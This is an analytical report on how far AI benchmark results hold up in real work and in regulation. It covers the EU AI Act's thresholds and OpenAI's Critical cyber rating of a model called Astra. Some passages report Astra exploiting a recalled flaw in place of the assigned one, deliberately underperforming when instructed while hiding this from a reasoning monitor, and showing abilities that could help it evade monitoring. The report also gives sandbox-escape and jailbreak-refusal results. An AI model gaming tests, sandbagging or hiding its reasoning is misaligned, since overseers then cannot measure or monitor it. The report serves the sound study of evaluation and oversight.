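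Desai and colleagues checked how well their rankings matched those of HELM, a large earlier collection of benchmark results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on four where formatting affected the results. Both figures are weak evidence because the comparison covered just three models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. If half of the benchmarks gave the same order as HELM and the rest swapped two neighbouring models, the average would be about 0.74.

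The finding that capability benchmarks mostly agree with each other is better support for stable rankings, since it comes from all 53 models. A model that leads on several of these benchmarks is probably more capable overall. Safety benchmarks disagree with each other, so the same argument doesn't work for safety.

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show how capable the models are. A regulator who wants to know whether any model can help an amateur build a weapon learns little from knowing which model is best. The model with the best average score is also not always the best choice. A weather model with the smallest average error could still be the worst at predicting floods. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that policymakers should use WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting model only if the benchmark's scores reflect the consequences of their decisions.

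### What 194,955 questions left out

A test can't provide evidence about an ability that none of its items require. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These abilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Caban says the gap covers "the entire public benchmark corpus", but the original study examined much less than that.

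That study, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), covers six benchmarks: MMLU, BBQ, CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The team chose them mainly because large developers often report them, and deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics. It is therefore less surprising that the study found no questions on AI development, since related tasks would probably appear in coding tests. METR's suite, for instance, includes seven research engineering tasks in machine learning.

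The number of questions is also misleading. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 from MMLU, but Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark has only 15,908. The count most likely includes the large set of practice questions distributed with MMLU for training models. If so, about half of the 194,955 questions never contribute to a published score. Removing them wouldn't change a count of zero, but the search would be less extensive than the total suggests.

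Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the questions. For each one, the team gave the model a list of 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, and told it to name any that the question tested directly, that a correct answer would demonstrate, or that were the question's main concern. A question could have several labels or none.

The researchers checked the method on 597 questions that experts had also labelled. Agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good on average, but the sample probably contained very few questions about evading oversight, if any, so the check provides little evidence about whether Gemini would have recognised one.

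Some of the study's labels are doubtful. Gemini classed 6,649 MMLU questions as tests of handling images or other media, although the questions are plain text, and Prandi and colleagues admit that this figure is misleading. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam's makers were anticipating risks, but the label is hard to reconcile with a collection of academic questions. The count of 88,648 MMLU questions on hallucination, the tendency to state false information as fact, results from treating any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

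The zeros are still believable, because they don't depend much on the classifier. Anyone who reads a sample of MMLU or CommonsenseQA will find exam questions and everyday puzzles, but no situation in which a model could hide its actions from a supervisor. The finding supports the narrow conclusion that scores on these six benchmarks, high or low, are not evidence about a model's ability to escape control. It doesn't show that nobody tests for such abilities, and Prandi and colleagues mention specialised, often confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

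## From benchmark results to results in real work

External validity is how well a test result holds outside the test. A model may have the ability that a benchmark measures and still be little use in an office or laboratory, where goals are vaguer, mistakes cost money and somebody has to check the work. Researchers have compared benchmark scores with expert reviews, controlled trials, company records and counts of finished products. Most of these comparisons show smaller effects than the scores would lead one to expect, but the size of the gap depends a lot on how researchers measure it.

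### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In a real project, a repair that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified would also need approval from a maintainer, the person responsible for the code. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

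The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another about what is good enough, or change their minds over time. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. With that average gap, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce acceptable code for about 36% of the problems.

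The maintainers rejected some changes because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other parts of the software, and some because they didn't fix the reported fault. An untidy change may need only a few minutes of editing, but one that passes the tests and breaks something else is more worrying, because a team that relies on the tests would install it.

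The study doesn't show that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. In other respects the comparison favoured the models. METR told the maintainers not to demand new tests with each change, and the repairs were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines of code on average.

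METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This is weak evidence that SWE-bench overstated the rate of progress, though the evidence that it overstated the level of useful work is strong.

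### Trials with experienced developers

A benchmark usually tests a model on its own, but most professionals use AI as a tool and do part of the work themselves. Controlled trials can measure whether this helps. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of METR's first trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on mature projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

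Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised both METR and outside experts, because the best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code collections. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18% for the original developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

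These results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

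Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%, although AI would save 20% across all ten. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much of the saving the trial could have missed this way. Its reanalysis finds speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. A deliberately high estimate is 20%.

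METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It is fair to conclude that the 19% slowdown measured in early 2025 is no longer a good guide to current tools. That figure is not a general finding about AI and programming, because it comes from 16 people using models that developers have long since replaced.

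### A laboratory trial with novices

Language models did well on biology benchmarks before anyone had tested whether they help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices could use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

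The study had 153 people in two nearly equal groups, so those percentages correspond to four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 by the usual approximation, so AI could have cut the chance of success to a fifth or nearly tripled it.

The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, which readers of the benchmark scores might have feared. It can't show that the models gave no help. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

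### What OpenAI and Google record about their own agents

AI companies can observe their agents at work every day. In September 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on how its agents performed, based on tasks its research staff had given to coding agents since January. An AI classifier read the records and judged whether each agent had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose over the period. However, among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, staff had stepped in at least once in more than half.

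According to OpenAI's November update, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates differed greatly between kinds of work. The rates below come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update.

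| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. It also says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

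Because the success rates differ so much, the overall rate depends on which tasks staff delegate. If half of the requests are for monitoring and half are for serving code, the average success rate is 52%. If monitoring rises to 70% of requests, the average rises to 63%, even though no agent has improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. The overall rate could also understate the agents' improvement if staff respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

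Google has published a comparable chart for only one period, with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although Google is automating some components of the work.

### Is the gap really 33-fold?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts these company records into time horizons and compares them with benchmark-based horizons. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and about 9 minutes for Google's. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he bases his objection to the well-known charts on these ratios.

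Naam's ratios imply benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, but nobody measured either one. He derived them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. Under that rule, a three-point error in a model's score changes its horizon by half. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he discusses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure instead of the derived horizons makes the gap 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. These smaller ratios aren't exact either, because they compare one company's model with another's, but they show how much of the headline gap comes from extrapolation.

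The two sides also measure the length of tasks differently. METR uses the time a newcomer would take. OpenAI uses "the estimated time a human would take" and doesn't specify whether that person already knows the company's code. If it means one of its own researchers, the 5- to 18-fold difference in time between METR's contractors and maintainers could apply here too. Dividing Naam's ratios by those factors leaves a gap of about 2- to 8-fold. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold, which would still leave benchmark horizons three to four times too long.

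Ambiguous requests matter most at high success rates. METR writes its tasks so that a capable person can finish them, but a busy researcher may ask for something unclear or impossible. If 15% of requests are of this kind and all of them fail, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools, which at least partly answers this objection. OpenAI also excluded uncertain outcomes from its September data, which makes the true success rate less certain. If an agent succeeds at 40 tasks, fails at 40 and has unclear results on 20, its published rate is 50%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

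Researchers also chose the companies' tasks by what they thought worth delegating, not at random or for difficulty. This may exclude both work that seemed hopeless for an agent and small jobs that were quicker to do by hand. METR's suite is also a selection, limited to tasks that software can score. Each set leaves out work that the other might include, and it is hard to tell whether this makes the ratio too high or too low.

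The choice of 80% matters even more. OpenAI's published rates for the two task lengths allow a rough estimate of other horizons, if one assumes METR's logistic curve and places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon estimated from OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
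| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October 80% horizon is close to Naam's. But the October 50% horizon is over two hours, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard rule was 11.3 hours, about five times as long. OpenAI's October agents included newer models, so comparing the same models would probably show a wider gap, though still far less than 33-fold.

The growth rates differ as well. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart, and the estimates support this. The 50% horizon still doubled about every five months, though this is slower than METR's recent trend of roughly three to four months. A likely explanation for the difference between the 80% and 50% horizons is that better models complete more of the long tasks, while unclear requests and broken tools continue to cause failures on tasks of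 every length.

A horizon estimated from two success rates can change a lot when one of them changes slightly. If agents had completed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, and the estimated 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. Horizons at success rates far from the measured ones are too uncertain to support a precise ratio.

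Naam is right that agents do worse on real research tasks than a reader of METR's chart would expect, and right to ask other companies for data like OpenAI's. The factors of 33 and 41 are much less reliable, because they combine a real difference in performance with an extrapolated benchmark score, different assumptions about who the human worker is, and a threshold at which the gap looks especially wide.

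### Benchmarks built from paid work

Some test makers have tried to close the gap by taking their tasks from real jobs. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce documents that professionals in 44 occupations make, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

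The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields including design, video and architecture. An agent gets credit only if its work would satisfy a reasonable client. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Results for AI on paid work in the autumn of 2025 differed widely, from almost half on GDPval to one in forty on the freelance projects. GDPval provides a clear brief and the necessary files, and most of its tasks end in a document, which suits language models. The freelance projects often need several kinds of software and many consistent files, and a single corrupt file can make the whole delivery worthless. A set of tasks therefore isn't representative of the economy just because people are paid to do them. An employer would learn more from whichever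 test resembles the work they need done. Both sets of scores are for 2025 models and are too old to describe what agents can do now.

METR has also tried measuring real work in money, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimates that each further 1% cut costs about $2,500 when people do the work, mostly spent on ideas that don't work out.

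Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while a person would have gained about 4% with the full budget, based on METR's estimate of human costs. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the better agents were cheaper only for small improvements. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and newer models might do better.

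### More code, but far fewer extra releases

If people become more productive, they should eventually finish more work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The 180% figure is the upper end of the increases in activity, so the gap is smaller for the other increases.

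Part of the difference may come from what the activity measure counts. A programmer with an AI tool may write longer code that does the same job, or split one change into several, and either would raise the count without adding anything for users. But even when the extra code is useful, releases don't increase in proportion to it. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A release then takes 77% of the former time, so a team can produce 30% more releases. The real share of coding is unknown here, but the example shows that both figures could be right even if none of the extra code is wasted.

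Economic forecasts that assume software output will grow in line with coding activity would be too high, and the number of releases would also be a poor measure of how capable the models are.

### Why good test results shrink in practice

A benchmark item has to state its goal clearly enough for a grader to score the answer. At work, finding out what the client or colleague wants can be a large part of the job. Written requests also leave out much of the necessary knowledge, such as why a team abandoned an earlier design or which untidy piece of code nobody should touch. A maintainer uses this knowledge without thinking about it, but an agent has to acquire it first.

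Checking takes time too. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. The person checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it is wrong. With 20 minutes of checking, the average time falls from 180 minutes to 117. With 90 minutes of checking, it rises to 187. In this simple case, an agent saves time only if checking takes less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task, or 83 minutes here. Monitoring a training run is easy to check, while a subtle error in code may take longer to find than the code would have taken to write.

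A more accurate model can therefore leave productivity unchanged for a while, if its remaining failures are so unpredictable that users still check everything.

Adoption also takes time, even at the companies that build the agents. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. Median use rose to more than $600 a day at list prices by mid-August, and to $2,400 by October. Most other organisations have older software, stricter rules about data, and fewer people on hand who can explain how the agents work.

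### When tests understate what AI can do

People can also get more out of a model in real use than in a test, because they can answer its questions, point out mistakes and let it try again. METR's review of code changes allowed none of this. The tests in that review rarely rejected valid repairs. Maintainers looked at AI changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, and found a valid repair for one.

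An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if its failures do little harm. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These researchers may be unusually enthusiastic, and the choice was hypothetical. But some effects at OpenAI didn't depend on opinion. Several teams that used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them, which no public benchmark would have predicted.

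METR judged that Anthropic's overall pace of development had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. thezvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both estimates are uncertain, but low success rates on individual tasks would have been a poor reason to dismiss the change, because a company can run thousands of attempts at once, discard the failures and build on the few that work.

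## Where laws and safety policies use benchmark results

The EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks in its criteria for which models need extra scrutiny, but the only numerical threshold it sets for a model's abilities is an amount of training compute. Developers' safety policies rely more directly on test results, although people still have to judge what the results mean.

### Article 51 and Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

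The EU AI Act has stricter rules for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", roughly a model so capable or so widely used that it could cause harm across the EU. Its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

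Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. It names no benchmark and sets no score. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

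The lawmakers treated compute as a starting point, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which explains the reasoning behind the article, describes it as one approximation of capability that benchmarks should supplement. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends and it doesn't change with the prompt or scaffold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and Ho and colleagues' rough estimates imply that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁵ operations to train, developers could match it two years later with about 3 × 10²³, far below the threshold.

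A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months, and many of those will be well behind the frontier.

Benchmarks would not remove the difficulty. The recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Many models would match the leaders on a saturated exam, but hardly any would on a test as hard as FrontierMath Erdős, so whoever chose the test would largely decide which companies had the extra duties. Under the recital, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of generality, capability and risk, which is a demanding requirement given how little evidence most benchmark makers provide.

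Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
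- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight these criteria. The Commission could designate a model with modest compute because it did very well on tests, or one with mediocre scores because thousands of businesses depend on it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons.

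The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority but listed the systemic-risk criteria as less urgent. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and the July text keeps the threshold at 10²⁵. In its published answers on the Act, the Commission leaves open both changing the threshold and adding others, and says that its AI Office intends to clarify how it will classify models. As of summer 2026, Article 51 therefore gives no benchmark score that would bring a model under the stricter rules.

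Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has also adopted an implementing regulation that covers its evaluations of general-purpose models. If it runs benchmarks in these evaluations, the scores could become evidence against a company, and the company could legally challenge any choice of prompt, scaffold or budget.

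### Compute and revenue triggers in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers developers based on the compute used to train their models, not on benchmark results. It applies above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies the cost of compliance. However, revenue does not measure what a model can do, so a start-up with a very capable model would escape the heavier duties. Test results come in later, through the safety framework that large developers must publish. The framework must explain which thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the state lets them choose the tests and the pass marks.

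### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of concern for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a model at the lower level, High, as one that can attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

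- it can find such flaws and develop working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention";
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition contains a number. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many", what makes a target "hardened" and which systems are critical.

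On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and published the test results two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

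| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analyse programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: break out of restricted software environments | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

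Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two benchmarks. All four show a large improvement over a model that OpenAI had rated High, but an improvement doesn't establish that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI doesn't specify a score on any of these benchmarks that would count as Critical.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one it recalled from the following year. OpenAI therefore built another set from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

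The evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from expert-led trials, which were not scored. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

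Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Both results can be right, because OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". Since a failed test may reflect a weak set-up, OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes. But two compromised products may not count as "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to judge that the model could compromise others too.

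OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra was safe enough to release. When tested with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to stop the remaining 8.5%. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards as a whole were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

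### Pass marks still require judgment

For biology, OpenAI does publish "indicative thresholds", but whether a model crosses one can depend on how OpenAI counts refusals. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI then counted the questions on which the model had refused or held back as correct, to avoid underestimating its knowledge, and the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That rule would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

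Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level in biology. OpenAI suspects that two of them are saturated, but it treats the model as High as a precaution. Astra fell short on all four current tests for the Critical level. OpenAI says it found those thresholds difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

The conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on low scores, which a model could in principle produce on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it hid its abilities in the biology tests. But OpenAI admits that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably.

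### What government testers contribute

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes research on models and testing, such as its analysis of cheating, and tests some models before release. For Astra, it examined whether people could still monitor the model by reading its reasoning. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take people under 4 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, up from 48%.

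OpenAI published these results in the system card, so developers also use the institute's work. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it would succeed. The institute had limited time, could not finish testing the model as an agent, and warned that contamination might have inflated the mathematics result. An outside test by a public body doesn't certify that a model is safe, but it is valuable because the company didn't choose how to interpret the results.

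The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as it was called until recently, has published guidance for testers as well as its own evaluations. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four US models on 19 benchmarks, and found the best US model ahead on almost all of them. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The centre's security tests are relevant to that advice, but the US lead in general ability is not, because a weaker model may still be good enough and cheaper.

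### Four roles for a test result

| Role | Example | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for duties | Benchmarks as a way to establish high impact capabilities under Article 51 | Which test to use and what score is high enough |
| Evidence in a safety judgment | OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical | Whether the results meet a threshold written in words |
| Comparison between models or countries | The US evaluation of DeepSeek | Whether the difference matters for the choice at hand |
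| Input to forecasts | OpenAI's preparations for High cyber capability | Whether the trend will continue, and how early to prepare |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models' cyber scores would keep rising and began to plan as though every new model could reach the High level. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. If the forecast had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost fairly little by preparing early, whereas a legal duty based on the same forecast would have bound companies whose models never reached that level.

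The same score can serve more than one purpose. A company might run a benchmark to compare two of its models, and a regulator might later use the result to decide whether a rule applies. The company, which had wanted a high score, would then have a reason to keep it low.

### The dispute over regulating by benchmark

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in a personal capacity, reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks. They conclude that benchmarking may be ill-suited to giving policymakers the assurance they want. Some problems are technical, such as contamination and poor documentation. Others come from commercial competition, which rewards record scores over wider social concerns. They also cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability, so a developer can present a more capable model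 as a safer one.

Eriksson and colleagues started their review from well-cited critical papers and followed those papers' references and later citations. They kept only publications whose main subject was the limits of benchmarks, and left out papers that simply proposed new ones. This is a good way to find out what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it can't show how often problems occur. The review supports their demand that benchmarks meet the same standards of transparency as the models they test, but it doesn't show that regulators would do better without benchmarks.

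In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) object to basing oversight on measurement at all. Once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure, as when schools teach to the test. They argue that AI makes this worse because a model adapts to its evaluation immediately, with no human in between. That overstates the case, because running a benchmark does not normally change a model unless a developer then trains it on the results or on similar tasks. But developers have strong reasons to do so, and a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour without further training.

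Gasser and colleagues want regulators to govern through learning and inquiry. The EU already has some of the powers this would need. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026. In some of them, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The answers can reveal a neglected warning or a broken safeguard, which no benchmark would find. But the regulator still needs to know what the model can do, and its questions about independent evaluations show that inquiry relies partly on tests.

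In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts most of the criticisms but argues that imperfect evaluations are far better than making policy without evidence. He considers ignoring test results as much a mistake as trusting them blindly. A result is useful only if policymakers know exactly what the testers did and what the score implies, and if the result could change a rule or plan.

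Whether an imperfect test helps depends on what people do after a model passes it. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 6 of them along with 9 harmless ones. Of the 15 flagged models, 40% are dangerous, so a regulator with few inspectors should start there. Of the 85 that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 5%, which is half the original rate but not zero. The test is a large improvement if the regulator would otherwise have inspected nothing, but it makes things worse if the regulator would have inspected all 100 properly and now approves the 85 without inspection.

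## Which policy conclusions the results can support

Policymakers use benchmark results to support five kinds of conclusion: that models can do something, that they can't, that one group of models is behind another, that progress will continue at its current rate, and that jobs or security will change by a certain amount. A sound test is almost enough to establish that a model can do something, but it provides only a small part of the evidence needed to estimate how many jobs will change.

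Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if benchmarks don't measure what matters for safety, policymakers may feel secure about unsafe systems or put unnecessary restrictions on safe ones. Before an AI system goes into use in a critical area such as healthcare, they want its developers to state which claims their tests are meant to support and why the results are valid evidence for those claims. This would make both mistakes less likely, but how much evidence is enough would still depend on how much harm each mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

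### "Models can do this"

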